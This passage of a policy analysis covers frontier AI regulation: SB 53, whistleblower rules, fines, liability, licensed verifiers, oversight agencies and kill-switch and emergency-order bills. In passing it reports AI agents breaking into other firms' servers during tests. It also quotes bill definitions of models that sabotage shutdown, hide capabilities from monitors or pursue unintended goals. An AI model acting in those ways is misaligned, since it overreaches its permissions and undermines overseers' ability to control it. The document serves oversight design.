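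The California framework must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally," but the law doesn't define "extensively." A researcher might give one model access to all of the company's code and consider that a small experiment. It would be better to base the duty on what the model can do inside the company. For example, the law could require a developer to complete an assessment before letting a model change training code, direct many other agents or reach the internet. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents both began in internal tests, so a rule that applies only to extensive use would take effect too late.

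### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its own framework. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. They must share the reports with directors every quarter, but withhold a report from any director accused of wrongdoing in it.

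An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence," that it would have acted the same way without the report. This is a strong protection because companies can usually find another reason to dismiss someone.

The law protects too few people, however. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." An engineer on a product team who notices that agents are reaching a forbidden part of the internet may not qualify. Other California law protects her if she reports a crime or a breach of regulations, but perhaps not if she reports something dangerous that is legal. The vetoed SB 1047 would have included contractors.

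Illinois went further on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act, a decision CSIS calls a missed opportunity. The EU's code of practice adds little whistleblower protection because the EU's general whistleblower directive is already strict.

The Great American AI Act draft banned retaliation against employees who reported violations of federal AI law, but it didn't require an anonymous channel or a notice of employees' rights. Trahan's summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower section. Congress could fill the gap by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025. Without it, a federal law that relies on companies to report their own incidents would lack one of the best ways to discover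 the incidents they hide.

### The record so far

California's legislature found in SB 53 that, while safety frameworks were voluntary, not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which CSIS cites, only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53. This was useful because readers could tell which promises the company regarded as legally binding and which it remained free to drop.

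The first prominent dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards to prevent the model from acting on its own against people's wishes, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it called its framework's wording ambiguous.

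That defence shows a problem with making companies follow their own policies, since the company benefited from an ambiguous sentence it had written. Courts often read an unclear insurance contract against the insurer that drafted it, and a legislature could tell them to read safety frameworks the same way. Companies might respond by promising less, which is another reason to set minimum requirements by law.

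It is much harder to tell how well incident reporting has worked. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due the same day. The public learned about the incidents of 2026 from companies, victims and testers, and SB 53 didn't require any of them to publish what they knew.

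Europe's record raises similar doubts. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several others signed the code of practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Although OpenAI had signed the code, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that the company did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

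OpenAI's silence in either case does not prove that it broke the law. The duty to report depends on the definition of a "serious incident," which mainly covers harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. A model's break-in to a computer system may not count if it does little damage. The institute wants regulators to read the definition more broadly, in line with its purpose, and to give companies more reason to report voluntarily.

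The number of fines is still a poor measure of either regime. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, and a contested case was unlikely to have finished by December. In California, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and much of the evidence is confidential. The New York and Illinois laws hadn't yet taken effect.

Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to get enough information about serious incidents, develop better ways to evaluate models, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The first is probably the easiest, since it mostly requires the legislature to remove the condition that someone has died or been injured.

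### Fines and what they deter

SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, while the federal proposals treat each day of a continuing violation as a new one. SB 53's penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but appears to face no fine under that clause.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Who can bring a case |
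|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | $3 million for a repeat violation | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the FRONTIER Act's daily fines might be less strict than the state laws if courts treat $1 million as the limit for a whole day. For one missing report, though, the daily fine is heavier than the state penalties. The act also lets a court order the company to comply, and it sets a much larger penalty for defying an emergency order.

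Daily fines sound enormous, but the companies are enormous too. The writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. The maximum fine for one violation lasting a year would be:

$1 million × 365 = $365 million

$365 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.365%

At that rate, the two companies together take in $365 million in about 32 hours. The same fine would be a much larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

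| Annual revenue | SB 53, one violation | FRONTIER Act, one violation for a year | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 73% | About 3% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 3.65% | 3% |
| $100 billion | 0.001% | 0.365% | 3% |

A company of that size could therefore keep paying the maximum fine for a single violation indefinitely, and a flat fine burdens the smallest developers most. The fine could still have some effect. Todd's figure combines two companies, which a regulator would fine separately. A company with billions in revenue may still be losing money, and one episode can involve several violations.

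A company deciding whether to break a rule weighs what it would gain against the fine and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a transparency report costs $3 million to prepare and a company that doesn't publish one has a 10% chance of getting caught. The fine has to exceed $30 million to make compliance cheaper, and the fine in the federal bill reaches that amount after 30 days. Since anyone can see that a report is missing, the real chance of getting caught is close to 100%, and a few days of fines would be enough.

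Suppose the company's framework requires it to delay a launch by a month, which would cost it $300 million in profit. Even if the regulator were certain to catch it launching early, thirty days of fines would come to $30 million, a tenth of the profit it gained. California's $1 million fine would make almost no difference. Fines of this size can get companies to do the paperwork, but they can't be the main reason a company holds back a dangerous model.

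Fines set as a percentage of revenue, as in the EU, account for differences in company size. Legislators could also take away whatever a company earned from the breach, which would match the fine to the incentive to break the rule. Either would work better if regulators were likely to detect violations. A company can hide an internal incident much more easily than a missing report, so legislators should set the heaviest fines for concealment and treat prompt, honest reports leniently. Otherwise, a company that finds a problem may decide it is safer not to investigate.

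### Liability for harm

Fines go to the government, so victims who want compensation have to sue. SB 53 doesn't change their rights. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Both are hard to prove when the company holds the evidence and even its own engineers can't fully explain why a model acted as it did.

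The problem is worse when nobody intended the action. If an employee broke into another firm's computers to help with his work, a court might hold his employer responsible. But an AI agent isn't an employee or a legal person, and the developer can argue that it neither ordered nor expected the attack. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, a court could then focus on what the agents did and how much damage they caused, with less need for proof that someone at OpenAI had been careless.

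A liability clause needs careful limits, because a customer may have removed a safeguard, given an agent far more access than it needed or ignored a warning. Customers have less reason to be careful if the developer pays for everything, but if they can always be made to take the blame, developers will write contracts that shift it to them. One reasonable approach would make the developer responsible for models in its own tests and internal use, where nobody else has control, and divide responsibility after release according to who could have prevented the harm.

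Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state law that would impose strict liability, meaning victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It would also allow class actions, give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue, and cancel contracts that shift a frontier developer's costs to others.

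Supporters of strict liability argue that it gives companies a reason to make models safe in ways no regulator has thought of. Critics reply that it could discourage useful products, since developers would pay for accidents that reasonable care couldn't have prevented. The objection is stronger for a widely sold model with millions of harmless uses than for an internal experiment in cyberattacks.

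Europe has also had trouble settling the question. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new law. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and don't require proof of carelessness. But they protect only individuals and generally apply only to products a company has put on the market. A business attacked by a model during an internal test would have to rely on national law.

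Developers would like some protection from lawsuits in return for following the rules, and it seems unfair that a company could do everything the government asked and still face a ruinous one. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that compliance shouldn't create immunity or even a presumption against liability. That position is safer while the standards are weak, because otherwise a company could defend itself in court by showing only that it had followed its own modest framework. American courts usually treat compliance with product safety rules as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, and the same approach would work for AI.

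Liability cannot cover the largest disasters. At $10 million a death, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, far more than any company could pay. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer, its owners lose no more money if it is worse, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the events these laws address. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and, if any plant has a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. A similar rule for frontier developers would guarantee victims some money and give insurers their own reasons to inspect a company before covering it.

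## Choosing who checks compliance and which body holds authority

A fine or a lawsuit deters a company only if someone outside it can find out what it did. Legislators must therefore decide who examines frontier developers, and which public body receives the results and acts on them. A government with few experts of its own must rely on private examiners, and will struggle to judge whether they are competent.

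### Auditors, licensed verifiers and government testers

The simplest check is a compliance audit, in which an outside auditor determines whether a company followed its own safety framework. Illinois requires one, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have one every year. The auditor doesn't judge the framework itself, so a company that promised very little could pass easily.

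An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to use one. The SAFE AI Act draft would instead have the government's own evaluators test models against standards the government sets.

Requiring audits without setting standards for them may achieve little. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but hardly any exist for catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the law gives no agency explicit power to write better ones. He expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

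### How the FRONTIER Act would use verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets out this procedure for very large developers:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the new under secretary for AI security writes the licensing rules. Applicants must submit a plan describing their tests and their staff's qualifications, and must show that they are independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer chooses a licensed IVO and hires it. This duty begins a year after the first IVO with room for a client receives its licence.
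3. The developer gives the IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models it uses only internally.
4. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate.
6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

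Sending the report to both at once makes it harder for a company to soften bad news before the government sees it. The IVO must also file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and the under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

The system would start slowly. The rules would take six months, developers would then have a year to hire an IVO, and the first report would take another six months. Those steps add up to two years, and the under secretary also needs time to consider applications.

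A developer might also ignore the IVO's advice. Bullock criticised the June draft for leaving unclear what happens if a company's safeguards are inadequate. The July bill penalises a company for failing to answer the IVO's report, but it doesn't plainly require the company to fix what the IVO found. The under secretary might be able to add that duty by regulation, but writing it into the statute would be safer, with a right for the developer to contest a recommendation it thinks is wrong.

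Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a looser version of this system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the IVO recognises the danger, which could be weeks earlier. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

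### What each examiner can see and do

| | Compliance auditor | Licensed IVO | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Records, staff and systems needed to check compliance | Records, staff and systems needed to judge the safeguards, on request | Whatever the law or an agreement allows; can include classified material |
| Competence | The developer judges it | The government checks it before granting a licence | Depends on federal pay and hiring |
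| Independence | The developer chooses and pays | The developer chooses and pays, but the government can revoke the licence | No client to please, but political superiors |
| Speed | Yearly | Every six months, or sooner if the risk changes | Quick once staff are in place, but hiring takes time |

A weakness of access "upon request" is that examiners have to know something exists before they can ask for it. METR and Redwood Research saw OpenAI's records for one week in July. An IVO would also have had a right to the records from May, but it might not have known to ask for them. An evaluator who works in the company's offices can hear about a strange test result in casual conversation.

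Government testers can handle secrets that private firms can't, such as data on nuclear weapons design. Some tests also require a copy of the model's weights, which makes the government a target for thieves. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* therefore proposes a small, highly secure computing facility cut off from outside networks. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips but would take a long time to build.

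The strongest argument for private verifiers is that the science of testing AI is unfinished. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that funding CAISI to run the tests wouldn't be enough because adequate tests don't exist yet, and that a market for verifiers would attract money and talent to invent them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) instead treats those tests as a prerequisite for audits. If nobody knows how to test AI systems adequately, licensing an organization can't make it competent to do so.

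The pool of experts is also small, and the same people move between companies, research groups and government. The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues lists about 18 writers and advisers. By publication, one had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California office that receives the law's incident reports. These moves are not improper, and a rule excluding everyone with industry ties might leave nobody qualified. It would be more practical to bar examiners from examining a recent employer or joining a company soon after examining it.

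### When the developer pays

Financial auditors have long faced this conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

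Neither case proves that the payments caused the failures. The rating agencies' models badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and an honest agency could have made that mistake.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and a colleague followed 473 factories and randomly placed about half under new rules (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under these rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy.

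Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than AI risk, since a second auditor can measure the same chimney again. Even so, the results suggest that legislators should worry about who chooses the auditor as well as who pays.

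The FRONTIER Act deals with only part of this problem. It bars a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest mostly to the under secretary's rules and requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report annually on IVOs' independence. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had approved proved to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives IVOs an incentive to be strict, though it may also encourage them to protect themselves with long lists of minor recommendations.

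The developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill doesn't expressly stop it from switching after a critical report. Probably no more than about ten companies would count as very large developers, so losing one client could cost an IVO much of its income. King expects competition to reward quality because no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier, but a developer choosing between two competent ones has little reason to hire the stricter one.

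The bill weakens the incentive further by protecting IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over a death or serious injury. Some protection makes sense, because few people would start a small testing firm if one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars. Allowing lawsuits for gross carelessness but capping the damages would keep some of the incentive without making the work uninsurable.

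Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to inspect auditors, stopped them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required a new lead partner on each company's audit every five years. These reforms helped, but they haven't made auditing reliable. In 2023 the board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower.

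Congress could adapt the Gujarat rules by having developers pay into a common fund and letting the under secretary assign each IVO to a developer for a fixed term. Government testers would repeat a random sample of the IVO's tests. The FRONTIER Act already allows extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, but it would leave that work to private organizations.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

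In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI systems. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

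These arrangements go well beyond what any American law requires. They will also show legislators what embedded evaluators can realistically do, just as voluntary safety frameworks showed them what was realistic before SB 53. Because METR works inside both companies, it may notice if one neglects a precaution the other takes.

The comparison with bank examiners makes oversight of the AI companies look stronger than it is, though. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, who works for the government, but no law stops Anthropic or OpenAI from ending its agreement after a damaging report. An agreed scope can also steer evaluators away from the most worrying work, and a delay of a few months can make a report on a frontier model useless. In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and its allies complained that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow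 them to."

Examiners who work inside a company can also become too friendly with it. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia University professor, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks and reluctant to raise concerns. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would having them report to a supervisor who works elsewhere.

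A law based on these agreements would give evaluators a right to stay, limit delays to a fixed period such as 30 days, and let someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary review disputed redactions in IVO reports, but only at the request of certain officials. The evaluator should also be able to request a review.

### Where public authority could sit

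An examiner's report is of little use unless a public body can read it critically and act on it. The main candidates for this role in the United States differ in what they know and in how exposed they are to political pressure.

| Body | Mandate | Money and staff | Political protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models by agreement; cannot regulate | $15 million a year; small staff | Weak; staff report informally to the White House |
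| Under secretary for AI security | Would license IVOs, set minimum rules and receive reports | The bill authorises no funding | Weak; the Secretary of Commerce makes the appointment |
| Energy Department | Would run compulsory tests | National laboratories and supercomputers | Limited; a cabinet secretary is in charge |
| National Security Agency | Measures models' cyber capabilities | Large staff; classified budget | Little public scrutiny |
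| New regulator | Whatever Congress writes | Starts from nothing | Could have fixed terms and its own income |

CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has the most relevant experience. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST and put it in charge of the verifiers. According to an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would authorise $100 million a year and let CAISI pay experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that a stronger centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. CAISI's present budget is less than a quarter of the lowest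 running cost.

The July bill gave the regulatory work to the under secretary instead. King supports this division, which would leave CAISI free to develop tests while other officials handle licences and penalties. Companies may share more with a testing centre that can't punish them. But the bill gives the under secretary six months to write several sets of rules and no money to hire people. It lets the under secretary charge large developers only enough to cover the cost of registering them. Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) that a House panel backed a separate bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. Legislators who favour King's approach would need to pass something like both bills.

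CAISI's recent history shows how quickly political control can change a technical body. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) added that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

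Closer ties to the White House could help officials act quickly in an emergency, but these ties also make it harder for the centre to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous or that a disfavoured company's model is not. The administration had already used export controls against two Anthropic models that summer, so companies have reason to want testers who can disagree with it.

The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would put testing in the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) says the tests would include deliberate attempts to find a model's vulnerabilities. The department has secure buildings, powerful computers and people who understand weapons, but much less experience of judging how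 well a private company manages its risks. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* notes that the department would have only 90 days to set up the programme. Within 360 days it would have to recommend a permanent system, which could involve licensing or a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is better suited to advising a civilian regulator than to regulating AI itself. It already decides which models count as "covered" under the June 2026 executive order. Few organizations know more about cyberattacks, and its staff can compare a model's abilities with those of foreign spies. But the NSA also breaks into computers. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could exploit it. Hackers then leaked the NSA's tool, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack of 2017. If a frontier model found a similar flaw,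 the agency might want to use it rather than have it repaired.

A new regulator would have a clear mandate and protections that Congress could write from the start, but it would take time to build. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, even with existing staff and laws to draw on. Bullock argues that this delay is a reason to start early, because the government can't develop expertise in the days or months after a crisis begins. He concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns, but thinks a legal structure would still help a later official who took them more seriously.

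### The American, British and European bodies

The British and European bodies have made different trade-offs. The figures for them below date from 2025.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | US Commerce Department | UK science and technology department | European Commission |
| Budget | $15 million a year | About £66 million a year | No comparable figure; about €9 million for outside help with safety testing |
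| Staff | Small | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in all, many not working on frontier models |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand information and access |
| Penalties | None | None | The Commission can fine developers |

The UK institute has about six times CAISI's budget and has used the money to hire people who can run difficult tests and recognise when something has gone wrong. But it has no legal power over companies, so a developer could refuse to share its next model. The EU's AI Office can demand access, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses, but the office also has to cover many other parts of the AI Act with a staff of similar size. Each approach needs part of the other, so Britain could give its institute a legal right to test and the EU could hire more testers. The United States has neither a well-funded institute nor a regulator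 with legal powers over frontier models.

### What carries over from nuclear power and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a budget of more than $900 million a year, roughly 60 times that of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and recovers most of it through fees on the companies it regulates. It keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and limits how long each can stay at one site. Plants pay for their inspectors but cannot choose them. A regulator for frontier AI could copy all of this.

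The NRC also shows the limits of legal independence. Its five commissioners serve fixed terms, and for decades presidents let them finish, but President Trump dismissed one in June 2025. A new AI commission could still make political interference slower and more visible than it is at CAISI, but legislators shouldn't expect fixed terms to prevent it.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting companies inspect themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration allowed Boeing employees to do much of the plane's safety approval work, partly because the agency lacked staff. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did this kind of work reported potential undue pressure. The internal safety teams that AI companies promised in the White House accord could face the same pressure, so outsiders need to test some of their conclusions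 directly.

Aviation also separates investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but writes no rules, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975. A similar board for AI could investigate events like the Hugging Face breach and would have less reason to hide a regulator's mistakes.

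The safety standard is the hardest part of aviation regulation to copy. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such figures because they know how the parts work and have decades of data on their failures. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for a frontier model.

More testing can't easily close the gap. To be 95% confident that a failure happens in less than a given share of runs, a tester needs a number of failure-free runs equal to about three divided by that share. For one failure in a million runs:

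3 ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 3,000,000 failure-free runs

The UK institute ran the cybersecurity challenge in which agents attacked real targets 122 times. Even if every run had gone well, the results would have ruled out only failure rates above about 2.5% (3 ÷ 122). They would also have applied only to that task, and only if the models behaved the same in tests as in real use.

An overseer can still check narrower claims, such as whether a company's monitoring catches planted misbehaviour within an hour or whether a skilled team can steal the weights. The FRONTIER Act requires IVOs to make a much broader judgment about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which will be an opinion however careful the tests are. The bill sensibly requires IVOs to describe the limits of each assessment. Legislators should also forbid companies from advertising a favourable report as proof that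 a model is safe.

### Signs of a captured or incapable overseer

A captured overseer serves the companies it is supposed to supervise, or politicians who want a particular result. An incapable one may have good intentions but can't find the problems. From outside they can look alike, because both produce few critical findings. Legislators can watch for more specific signs:

- The overseer learns about serious incidents from journalists or victims, though companies had a duty to report them.
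- Verifiers almost never fail anyone, or developers replace the ones that do.
- Government testers rarely repeat a private verifier's work, or repeat it and always agree.
- Companies decide which weeks, models or staff the examiners see.
- Senior posts stay empty, or experts leave for the companies faster than the overseer can replace them.
- The overseer stops publishing, or publishes only findings that suit the government.
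- So few verifiers hold licences that revoking one would leave a developer with nobody to hire.

No single sign proves that a body has been captured. A verifier that never fails anyone may have careful clients, and a testing centre may have good security reasons to withhold a report. However, CAISI already has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The UK institute, by contrast, publicly described how it had contributed to the Mythos 5 incident through errors that a captured body would have had strong reason to hide.

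A legislature can also test the overseer. It could ask an outside team to plant a known flaw in a test model or, with a company's consent, a false entry in its records, and see whether the examiners find it. Airport security agencies run similar tests. In 2015, according to press reports, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure that ordinary paperwork had not revealed.

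## Deciding when government may stop, license or slow development

An overseer who finds a dangerous model can do little unless someone has the power to stop it. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on stopping a frontier model, though several bills proposed one. The Commerce Department had already stopped two models that summer, using a law written for other purposes.

### Stopping a model without an AI law

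In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order that disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the block as temporary.

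Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive a technology, including foreigners inside the United States. A company that can't check every user's nationality may have to block everyone, which is probably why the controls cut off Americans too.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release, so the request delayed that release by about 12 days.

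The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none creates one alone. The government decided which standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. The group also infers that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen Anthropic lose two products. OpenAI confirmed only that the government had asked, but after seeing that, it probably didn't feel free to refuse. The argument is mostly convincing, although under a real licensing law, every developer would at least know what it had to prove.

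The group accepts that restricting Mythos may have been justified, but worries that a president could use the same power for other ends. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk." The group also imagines an administration letting one party's national committee use a new model before an election while refusing the other's. It wants any restriction to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule it.

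When Congress rewrote export law in 2018, it exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Export controls are also badly suited to dangers inside a company, because they generally don't stop American staff from using a model in an American office.

### A required off switch

The mildest proposed power would require companies to be able to shut down their models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write the rules. Companies would need the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down completely. The department would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving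 customers to an earlier version. These steps could allow a hospital that depends on a model to keep working during an emergency.

The department could order a company to use these controls once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- A model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
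- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- A model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm." The bill's text is narrower in one way, because a company whose tests showed that its model could help make a weapon would not be subject to an order until an incident occurred. It is much broader in another, because a customer-service agent that gave unauthorised refunds would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The bill requires a proportionate response, which should prevent a shutdown over refunds, but a tighter definition would be safer.

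The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing." The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government could have replied that the agents had left the test when they reached another company's servers. Sponsors could settle this by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The bill covers companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it also appears not to cover a developer that uses its best model only internally.

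A shutdown order has no expiry date and nobody has to review it, so it could outlast the danger. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and must comply in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

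The July FRONTIER Act would let the government step in before any harm occurred. Under the U.S. House text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." An order could cover everything the developer does with the model, or only certain users, purposes or means of access. It could also allow use to continue with a particular safeguard.

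In the first of two stages, the Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for this, the Secretary can skip the notice but must explain why in writing.

To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a full written finding that states the facts and the main reasons. The finding must apply any relevant testing methods the Commerce Department has published. The Secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement.

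The table shows the longest normal timetable, counting from the day the developer receives a provisional order.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send Congress the order and the reasons for it |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
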